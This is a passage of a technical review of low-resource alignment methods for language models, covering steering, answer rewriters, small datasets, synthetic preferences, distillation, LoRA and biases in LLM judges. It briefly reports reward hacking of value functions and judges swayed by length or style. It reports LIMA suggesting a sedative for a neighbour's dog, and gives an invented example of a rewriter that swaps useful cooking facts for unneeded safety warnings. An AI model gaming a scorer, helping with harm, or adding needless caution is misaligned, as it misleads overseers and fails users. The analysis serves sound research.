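The gradient ∇V points in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. V estimates the same kind of value as the prefix scorers in reward-guided decoding, but it takes activations as input instead of text, so it needs only two or three layers. Small steps keep the activation close to the original, much as the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the trained model close to the original model.

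In their experiments, Kong and colleagues edited only the last layer's output, from which the model computes its token probabilities. Such an edit affects the rest of the answer only by changing which token the model chooses, so RE-Control in this form is quite close to reward-guided decoding. An edit at an earlier layer also feeds directly into the computation for later tokens.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the human-preferred answer in the dataset. SHP is a set of preferences between replies on Reddit.

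| Model and dataset | Unedited | Fixed direction | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 57.6% | 64.3% | 75.6% |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 42.3% | 52.6% | 58.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 40.3% | 49.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 56.3% | 57.0% | 71.0% |

RE-Control took 1.4 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary generation. Adding a prompt that asked for helpful and harmless answers raised all four scores again, to between 63% and 80%. Kong and colleagues used models that were already instruction-tuned, so these results don't show whether RE-Control can align a base model. RE-Control can also exploit errors in its value function. When the step size was too large, the reward fell and the measures of variety and relevance dropped almost to zero.

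Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, trained the value function on preference pairs as well as single scores. They added the Bradley–Terry loss and a term that keeps the value of the model's own answers near the value of preferred answers. With both additions, the win rate rose in all 12 comparisons (two models, two datasets and three judges), though by less than two points in ten of them. The Bradley–Terry loss alone sometimes made the results worse, which Ashrafi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. DPO beat the original RE-Control in 11 of the same 12 comparisons.

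### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers have mostly compared steering with other methods by trying to make a model mention a topic or adopt a style. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this with two Gemma-2 models and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Directions computed as differences between average activations were among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, but not for steering.

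Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, did poorly at both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, consider this result partly unfair. They got close to the score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, by choosing the features with supervision, though this uses some of the labels the method would otherwise save.

The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) did beat prompting on AxBench. It trains an edit to imitate how a prompt changes the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. It scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more clearly, but on the smaller model they became noticeably less relevant to the question.

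In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. The table shows some of their results for the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B, as changes from the unsteered model. A judging model gave marks from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept expression gained | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, four other languages |
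|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The difference of averages reduced fluency and relevance almost as much as it increased concept expression. Yang and colleagues then averaged eleven side effects, including changes in knowledge, maths, refusals and social bias. No steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without also having more side effects, on either of the two models they tested. Some loss of relevance is probably unavoidable when a method forces an unrelated topic into an answer, so the tests may overstate how much steering for alignment would harm answers.

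They also found evidence that steering directions mix several traits. Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it was not aimed at, and reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains. This suggests the gains came from the direction itself, because a random disturbance would probably have had similar effects when reversed.

Prompting had an advantage in these tests because developers had already trained the models to follow instructions. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in both base and instruction-trained versions, with 60 concepts and general prompts such as "Tell a story". Steering could make the base models mention the concept, but they became less fluent and followed the prompt less well. One base model, steered towards carrots, kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot."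 In the instruction-trained versions, steering barely worked. Prompting and a small amount of SFT were better both at getting the models to mention the concept and at keeping them fluent.

Removing toxicity, a task much closer to alignment, gave the opposite result. Every steering method removed more toxicity than prompting or SFT did. This is the best evidence here that steering has a use in low-resource alignment. But we can't tell from this experiment how useful the less toxic answers were, because the judging model's safeguards often stopped it from scoring whether they still followed the prompt.

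### Damage to fluency and accuracy

Adding a trait seems to be riskier than suppressing one. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues found in *Steering at the Source* (2026) that answers lost coherence earlier and faster when they amplified a persona than when they steered towards neutral text. Tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict this loss, so a developer who checks only standard benchmarks could miss it.

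Perplexity is also a poor check of fluency. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and a judge's fluency scores, because repetitive text is predictable and so has low perplexity. The share of distinct words in a text, which is just as easy to compute, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

Steering can also lower accuracy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared automatic feature steering with a simple prompt on multiple-choice questions in two Llama models.

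| Model and measure | Unsteered | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

Steering damaged the larger model less, but its accuracy still fell by 12 points. The damage also depends on the trait. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion largely preserved its abilities, while steering it towards honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, by 16 points. The method edits activations that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. Activations from neutral text also fell on that side, so the method edited harmless answers too.

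Steering did much better on a narrow reasoning task, judging whether an argument is logically valid even if its conclusion is unbelievable. According to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma-2-9B scored 98.3% in English with steering, 98.8% with SFT and 69.9% when prompted to reason step by step. But steering worked by suppressing the meaning of the text, and the models did much worse on factual tasks. An edit that helps with one kind of question can therefore hurt on another if a developer leaves it on for every question.

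### Learning to correct an answer

Rewriting avoids this interference because the first model generates its answer normally. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to read a question and another model's answer and write a better answer. The small model needs only text, so it also works with closed models, and one trained copy can serve many different models.

Correcting can be easier than answering because the first answer already contains most of the facts and structure. The rewriter can copy what is good and change the rest. If x is the question, y₀ the first answer and y₁ the corrected one, training minimises

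−log μ(y₁ | y₀, x)

where μ is the rewriter. This is ordinary SFT with the first answer added to the input. To see why it helps the combined system, let π be the first model. The system can reach y₁ through many different first answers, so

P(y₁|x) ≥ μ(y₁|y₀, x) · π(y₀|x)

Taking negative logarithms gives −log P(y₁|x) ≤ −log μ(y₁|y₀, x) − log π(y₀|x). The last term does not depend on the rewriter, so training the rewriter lowers an upper bound on the SFT loss of the whole system. Coverage matters less than in best-of-N, because the rewriter can add a sentence that the first model would almost never write. But the accuracy of that sentence depends on the rewriter's own knowledge, which is more limited than the first model's.

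Ji and colleagues trained their rewriter on about 50,000 examples based on 27,000 questions. Open models such as Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B-Chat wrote the first answers, and GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised them according to written principles. Answers that already met the principles stayed unchanged. Someone who downloads the finished rewriter needs few resources to use it, but its training data depended on much stronger models.

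Training the rewriter to copy answers unchanged before its main training improved its final results. Ji and colleagues also found a direction in the rewriter's activations that controls how much it changes an answer. Adding the direction made it edit more heavily, and subtracting it made it copy more.

### What rewriting gains and loses

Ji and colleagues tested rewriters of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the answers of 11 models. They report that the 7-billion-parameter rewriter improved helpfulness by 68.9% on average, which matches the average for two datasets, one of empathetic conversations and one of dialogue summaries. On two sets of safety-related questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, helpfulness improved by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. These are the changes for some of the models.

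| First model | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +47.0% | +38.2% | +70.7% | +11.8% |
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +25.8% | +16.3% | +28.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +19.9% | +7.4% | −5.7% | +22.1% | +1.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | +2.4% | −6.6% | +4.1% | +9.1% |

Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained most. Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers were already cautious, and on HarmfulQA they became slightly safer but less helpful. With the 13-billion-parameter rewriter, helpfulness instead rose by 6.3%, so a larger rewriter may be less likely to make answers less helpful. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA fell slightly with all three rewriter sizes. The drops are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that a small model can correct GPT-4's factual errors.

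Judges may still like the rewritten answers. The 2-billion-parameter rewriter raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 55.0% to 58.3%. But GPT-4 Turbo is far behind current models, and when the first answer is better, a small rewriter has less room to improve it and more good content it could damage.

*A unified evaluation framework for revising inappropriate arguments with edit-level guidance* measured the conflict between improving an answer and keeping its content. A rewriter trained only to make arguments appropriate scored 0.720 for appropriateness but 0.191 for similarity to the original. When training gave similarity more weight, appropriateness fell to 0.289 and similarity rose to 0.829. A balanced version did better overall than either, but a developer still has to decide how much of the original content to risk losing.

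An invented example shows how a rewriter can do harm while sounding more careful. Somebody asks how to roast chicken thighs, and a strong model answers:

> They need 35 to 40 minutes at 200 °C, until the thickest part reaches 74 °C, and then five minutes to rest.

A small rewriter turns this into:

> Food safety is very important! Rinse the chicken well to remove bacteria, then roast it until it is fully cooked. Always wash your hands and chopping board after touching raw chicken.

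The advice about hands and chopping boards is an improvement. But the rewriter dropped the time and both temperatures, and rinsing raw chicken spreads bacteria around the kitchen. A judge that looks for warnings could easily rate the second answer higher.

A strong model can also revise its own answers. When Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise and correct itself, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% with the 7-billion-parameter rewriter. Harmlessness rose more with the rewriter, by 26.9% compared with 15.3%. This would make sense if the small model had learned what a safe answer looks like but had less knowledge of the subject.

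## Training on little data, synthetic preferences and small adapters

The methods described so far leave the large model's weights unchanged, and most of them add computation to every answer. Changing the weights takes more work at the start, but afterwards the model answers at its usual speed. Developers can reduce this initial work by using few examples, having other models write and label the data, or training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

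### A thousand chosen examples

LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples with ordinary SFT, is the best-known case of using little data. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. They wanted varied questions but answers in a uniform style, so they filtered out forum answers that were very short, written in the first person or dependent on other posts.

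Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

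The test prompts were also quite close to the training data. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 answers themselves and found that 50% were excellent and 12% failed, but 43 of the 50 prompts had a training example in a similar format. On 20 prompts without one, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that LIMA learned more than the formats in its training set.

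To find out what made the data effective, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the grade by about half a point. The filtered Stack Exchange examples also led to higher grades than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Increasing the amount of Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold made no difference.

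Later work supports the findings on quality and variety more than the one on quantity. Zhao and colleagues also found that quality mattered, but their SFT models kept improving with more data. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same for reasoning. Grading for helpfulness may not detect that kind of improvement, and adding data from a single source may not produce it.

A small dataset also leaves gaps. LIMA's training set had no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow a request within three exchanges. This gap was easy to find and fix, since adding 30 conversations cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

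Safety is harder to teach with so few examples. LIMA's training set included 13 examples that refused a harmful request in part or in full. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something "natural" into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog, LIMA recommended a sedative and gave details of the tablets. Thirteen examples can teach a model how to word a refusal, but they cover few of the ways a request can be harmful.

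### Letting the model generate the rest

Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, started from 9,000 labelled examples and had the model generate everything else. They used the base model Llama 3 8B, 5,000 prompts with answers, and 4,000 answers that people had scored from 0 to 10. Their method has four stages:

1. **Prompts.** The base model sees a few of the 5,000 prompts and writes a new one. Repeating this produced 100 million different prompts, which the researchers grouped into a million clusters. Each training round takes 50,000 clusters and one unused prompt from each.
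2. **Answers.** Two models trained on the 5,000 examples and the latest version of the model write 200 answers to each prompt between them.
3. **Judging.** A copy of the base model, trained on the 4,000 scored answers, picks the best of the 200.
4. **Training.** SFT trains the base model on the chosen answers from all rounds so far, together with the original 5,000 examples.

This is best-of-200 sampling, except the computation happens before anyone uses the model. After ten rounds, the model has learned to give the kind of answer the judge would have selected, so it needs to generate only one answer per prompt.

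At first the judge gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 10, so many of the 200 answers tied. Yasunaga and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 20% chance of an 8, 50% of a 9 and 30% of a 10, and another answer 30%, 60% and 10% for the same scores. The most likely score is 9 for both, but the averages are 9.1 and 8.8. Averaging raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether judges and reward models pick the better answer, from 66.9% to 84.6%. Training the judge on 20,000 of its own scores added another 1.7 points.

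The final model nearly matched Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta trained using millions of human annotations. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.8%, compared with 22.9% for Instruct and 1.1% for the base model with three examples in its prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's scores out of 10.

| Model | Average of five chat tests | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, three examples in the prompt | 4.00 | 3.58 | 3.37 |
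| After SFT on 5,000 examples | 7.94 | 7.60 | 7.18 |
| After ten further rounds | 8.22 | 7.86 | 7.67 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 | 8.06 | 7.48 |

The first 5,000 examples closed 93% of the average gap to the Instruct version, and the next ten rounds, with half a million generated examples, closed most of the rest. Chat scores usually rise fast and then level off, so a small, well-chosen subset of a dataset can do nearly as well as all of it. Choosing well matters more for hard questions. Taking one prompt from each cluster raised the reward-model score by 0.24 on MT-Bench but only 0.05 on ordinary instructions, compared with sampling the same number of prompts at random.

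A model that learns from its own answers can reinforce its own mistakes. When only the latest model wrote the answers, Yasunaga and colleagues saw more invented facts and slightly lower scores on science questions. So they kept the two early models as writers, and restarted each round from the base model to prevent losses of ability from building up.

ALMA reduces the need for human labels but saves little else. Aligning a model with 8 billion parameters took 512 H100 chips about five days, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours. Yasunaga and colleagues left a closer study of safety to future work, so the paper gives no evidence that 9,000 labels are enough for safety.

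### Preference labels from a tiny model

Models can write pairs of answers cheaply, but human preference labels are expensive. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) tests whether a model with only 125 million parameters can label the pairs instead.

They split 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF in half. They trained the small model on the human labels in one half, using SFT and then DPO. The small model then labelled the other half, marking as preferred the answer whose log-probability DPO had raised more. They trained larger models on that second half, once with the small model's labels and once with the original human ones. The table shows the scores from a separate reward model.

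| Model trained | Small model's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |

The small model's labels did slightly better in every case, but it is safer to call the two sets of labels equal, because GPT-4 preferred the answers from each resulting model about half the time when it compared them on 100 prompts. The size of the labelling model hardly mattered either. OPT-1.3B scored 4.78 with labels from a model of its own size and 4.91 with labels from Llama-3-8B. Labels from GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on these preferences, led to a score of 4.52.

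It is surprising that this works, since the small model agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. Tao and Li found that it mostly disagreed on pairs of similar quality, where people are unreliable too. In 44% of the disagreements, the separate reward model agreed with the small model. One human annotator preferred the response "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?" to a list of healthy vegetables.

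Another experiment suggests that much of the gain does not depend on the labels. Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B only on pairs where the small model's label differed from the human label. Its score still rose by 1.79, compared with 2.61 for the full set. The training began with SFT on the chosen answers, and either answer in a pair probably teaches a model that has not been fine-tuned something about how to reply. A model that has already learned this would benefit less from noisy labels.

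The small model also needed 50,000 human labels of its own. With about 6,000, the score was 4.31, which matched human labels on the same pairs (4.37) but fell short of the 4.84 above. Gains also levelled off in the human-label runs. The small model used fewer comparisons in that test, leaving about 94,000 for the larger model, which did no better with them than with 50,000.

### Learning from two weak answers

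SFT on a weaker model's answers usually makes a model worse, because the model learns to imitate them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same answers can improve a stronger model if each is paired with an even weaker answer. DPO then teaches the model the difference between the two, so it can improve even if its own answers are already better than both.

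Their simplest experiment measured how many bold section headings a model wrote per answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 before further training and 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings. After DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. After DPO with the preference reversed, it averaged 1.1.

They then applied this to a full-scale recipe, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones, and nobody checked which was better. The original Tülu 3 data used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4o. The last column shows how well the models resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

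| Preference data | Average of 11 tests | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 76.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 79.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 83.4 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 | 84.2 | 79.1 |

Preference data from the best pairs of small models matched the original data on average. Model size was a good substitute for a judge, since choosing the larger model's response gave the same preference as GPT-4o on 80.5% of response pairs. The same Qwen pairs also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B.

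Geng and colleagues proved a simplified version of the idea for linear classifiers. A classifier's accuracy there depends only on the angle between its weights and the ideal ones. Let θ_c and θ_r be the weights of the better and the worse teacher, scaled to length 1. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's labels moves its weights, on average, along

θ_c − θ_r

Teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% have cosine similarities of 0.59 and 0.31 with the ideal weights, so the difference between their weights moves the student 0.28 units in the right direction. This difference also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are almost always unrelated to the student's own errors, so they do little harm if training stops in time. For a student that is already 80% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would help with more than 2,000 dimensions.

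Real language models are less predictable. Pairing answers from Qwen 72B with answers from the 32B or 14B version made the Tülu model worse, perhaps because both answers were far better than its own and DPO lowered the probability of both. The preferred answers also have to be reasonably good. Qwen 1.5B is much weaker than the Tülu model, and its answers helped less than the difference in quality would suggest.

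The larger model in a pair can also be the worse one for some purposes. Jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the best Qwen pairs, and Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1). On this view, the student learned to prefer the less safe model. This can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was safer. The original data caused a large drop too. Prompts that are mostly about being helpful probably do little to teach a model to resist manipulation.

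These results also depend on earlier alignment. The Tülu model had already undergone SFT on more than 900,000 examples, and the small Qwen models came from a company with large resources. Weak pairs can replace expensive preference data, but nobody has shown that they can align a base model from scratch.

### Training on half an answer

Another way to train on less data is to shorten the answers. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in each preference pair to the same fraction of their length. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They also used one of the datasets, Skywork, for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before DPO, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

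| Part of each answer kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 24.9% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

Training on half of each answer gave the full gain from DPO, while training on a quarter gave none. The result also held for reward models trained on human-written answers, so it is not specific to text from language models. It fits the earlier evidence that alignment changes the opening of an answer most.

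Accuracy shifted more in some categories than the averages suggest. With only the first half of each Skywork answer, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while its accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. Something in the second half of those answers must have lowered its accuracy on reasoning while raising it on chat.

Qi and colleagues warn that training on the openings of answers may raise test scores while moving a model further from what people want. If two solutions to a maths problem differ only in the last line, where one has the wrong number, their first halves are identical and a model can learn nothing from comparing them. The savings are also modest, because somebody has to write and label the full answers before anyone can cut them.

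### Passing alignment from a small model to a large one

Training a large model on a small model's answers is risky for the reason that Geng and colleagues give. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tries to make those answers better before the large model sees them:

1. DPO aligns a small model.
2. The small model writes an answer to each prompt, always choosing the token with the highest value of (1 − α) · log[π_aligned(z|s) / π_start(z|s)] + α · log π_aligned(z|s). It ignores tokens with less than 10% of the top token's probability.
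3. SFT trains the large model on these answers.
4. The large model answers the same prompts itself, and DPO trains it to prefer the small model's answers from step 2.

With α = 0, step 2 is the same as alignment-aware decoding, which chooses the token whose probability DPO raised most. Suppose two tokens had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 before DPO, and the aligned model gives them 0.5 and 0.4. Ordinary decoding chooses the first token. At α = 0.5, step 2 chooses the second, because its probability doubled while the first one's fell. The extra computation is needed only once, when the small model generates the training data.

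Models with 3 billion parameters taught larger ones from the same family. The win rates are length-controlled on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary on Arena-Hard.

| Training of the large model | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct version) | 32.3% | 40.1% | 28.1% | 25.2% |
| SFT, small model before DPO | 17.8% | 31.3% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
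| SFT, small model after DPO | 33.0% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| Tao and Li's method | 36.8% | 52.0% | 30.8% | 34.0% |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 38.7% | 57.8% | 33.7% | 39.2% |
| All four steps | 43.0% | 61.2% | 38.3% | 43.3% |

The improvement over plain SFT is large, and the methods ranked in the same order when GPT-5 was the judge. The large model also scored far above its teacher, the small Qwen model, which had a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after ordinary DPO.

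The method also avoided most of the forgetting that imitation causes. Plain SFT on a small model's answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 80.4% to 75.3% and on MMLU from 71.8% to 67.6%. After all four steps, the scores were 80.2% and 71.4%.

But the comparison leaves out running DPO directly on the large model. The reward model that ranked the small model's answers for DPO could also rank the large model's answers, and a developer could train on those. For the small Qwen model, this direct approach raised the win rate from 13.8% to 29.4%. Without the same test on the large models, we can't tell whether going through a small model has any advantage beyond being cheaper. The large models were also already aligned, as in most of this research.

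### Learning from a stronger teacher

More often the teacher is the stronger model. In ordinary distillation, it writes answers and SFT trains a smaller or less aligned student on them. This is cheap if the teacher already exists. The student quickly picks up the teacher's tone and layout, but ability is harder to copy. Judges can miss the difference, as one did when judging maths answers from Raghavendra and colleagues' LIMA-trained model.

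Part of the trouble is that the student only sees text that the teacher wrote. If it makes an arithmetic slip in the second line of its own solution, it is in a situation that a good teacher's answers rarely contain, and it has had no practice at recovering. *On-Policy Distillation*, which Kevin Lu published in October 2025 in Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, the research blog of an AI company, deals with this by letting the student write the answers. The teacher then scores each of the student's tokens, and training lowers the average of

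log[π_student(z|s) / π_teacher(z|s)]

over the student's own text. This is the KL divergence from the RLHF objective, with the teacher in place of the starting model. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is 2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the value is −0.18, so the student learns to choose it slightly more often. The student gets a signal for every token, whereas a reward model gives one score for the whole answer.

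Like emulated fine-tuning, this simple form of the method needs access to token probabilities and a shared vocabulary. It also can't correct the teacher's flaws. If the teacher confidently repeats a popular misconception or is easy to jailbreak, the training pushes the student toward the same behavior.

### Small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights that training changes. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

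W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 2 · 4,096 · 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. Training changes only the weights in B and A. A rank of 1 would reduce their number to 8,192.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Common training algorithms store a gradient and two running averages for every weight they train, and LoRA needs these only for A and B, though the whole model still has to fit in memory. The saving in computation is smaller because every example still has to pass through the whole model. LoRA skips one of the three large calculations that a training step normally does for each matrix W, the one that works out how W should change. It still has to calculate the output and pass the error back to earlier layers.

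That agrees with the figure in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing a September 2025 report of the same name by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines. The report found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute when set up correctly. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* confirmed this for Qwen3-4B in both SFT and reinforcement learning with a small amount of data.

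LoRA's results depend heavily on its setup. The best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so a team that reuses its full fine-tuning settings could get poor results and wrongly blame LoRA. According to a reader's notes on the report, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters should cover both the feedforward and attention layers, and LoRA handles large batches of examples less well.

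An adapter can also be too small for its data. SFT on half a million long answers, as in ALMA, may give a small adapter more to learn than it can hold. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives it far less. Each answer is right or wrong, so its reward carries at most one bit, and even a rank-1 adapter has room for the 10,000 bits that ten thousand answers could provide. LoRA therefore suits the small datasets that low-resource alignment tends to use.

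LoRA does not fix bad labels or gaps in the data, and a model with an adapter can still forget, because the update BA changes the output of every matrix it is added to. But the original weights stay intact, so if the adapter harms the model's maths or its refusals, the developer can remove it and restore the original model.

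## Whether the test scores measure quality and alignment

Many of the results so far depend on scores given by a language model. This is a particular problem for low-resource methods, because they often change an answer's style before anything else, and the scoring model may rate the new style higher even if the content is no better.

### How a judge produces a score

A judge can be a reward model, or an ordinary language model that reads one or two answers and writes a score or picks the better one. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo reads the tested model's answer and a reference answer in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge has no answer key, so it may miss a confidently stated mistake.

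Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much length affects the AlpacaEval score. They prompted the reference model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers beat the model's ordinary answers 22.9% of the time, and the detailed answers beat them 64.3% of the time, although the concise prompt still asked for all the necessary information.

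Their length-controlled win rate comes from a regression on the judge's past decisions:

P(win) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γₓ )

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model, and d is how much longer its answer is than the reference model's. Dividing d by s, the standard deviation of these length differences, puts them on a common scale. φ is the effect of length, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the result. After fitting the formula, they remove the length term and average the resulting predictions.

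Suppose the first and last terms add up to zero and φ is 0.8. An answer one standard deviation longer than the reference wins about 65% of the time. At three standard deviations, the win rate rises only to about 69%, because tanh levels off. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers.

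The regression that adjusts scores for answer length works less well when a model's answers are all of similar length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both short and long answers from every model. If a method makes almost every answer long, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the method.

Length control also leaves other biases in place, such as a preference for lists and for the judge's own answers. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. But Mistral Large also gave other models higher win rates, and all three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order.

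Even when texts are of similar length, an aligned model's style is easy to recognise. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base and aligned models continue the same human texts and kept only continuations of similar length. One AI-text detector flagged 98.5% of the aligned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. Judges could therefore still react to style after length is controlled for, though this result doesn't show that they reward it.

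### Lists, confidence and other features

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such reactions in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, using pairs of answers that people had ranked. For each feature, such as a confident tone, a model rewrote the worse answer to add it and the better answer to remove it. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better. The table shows how often a judge that had ranked the original pair correctly got the rewritten pair wrong.

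| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% |

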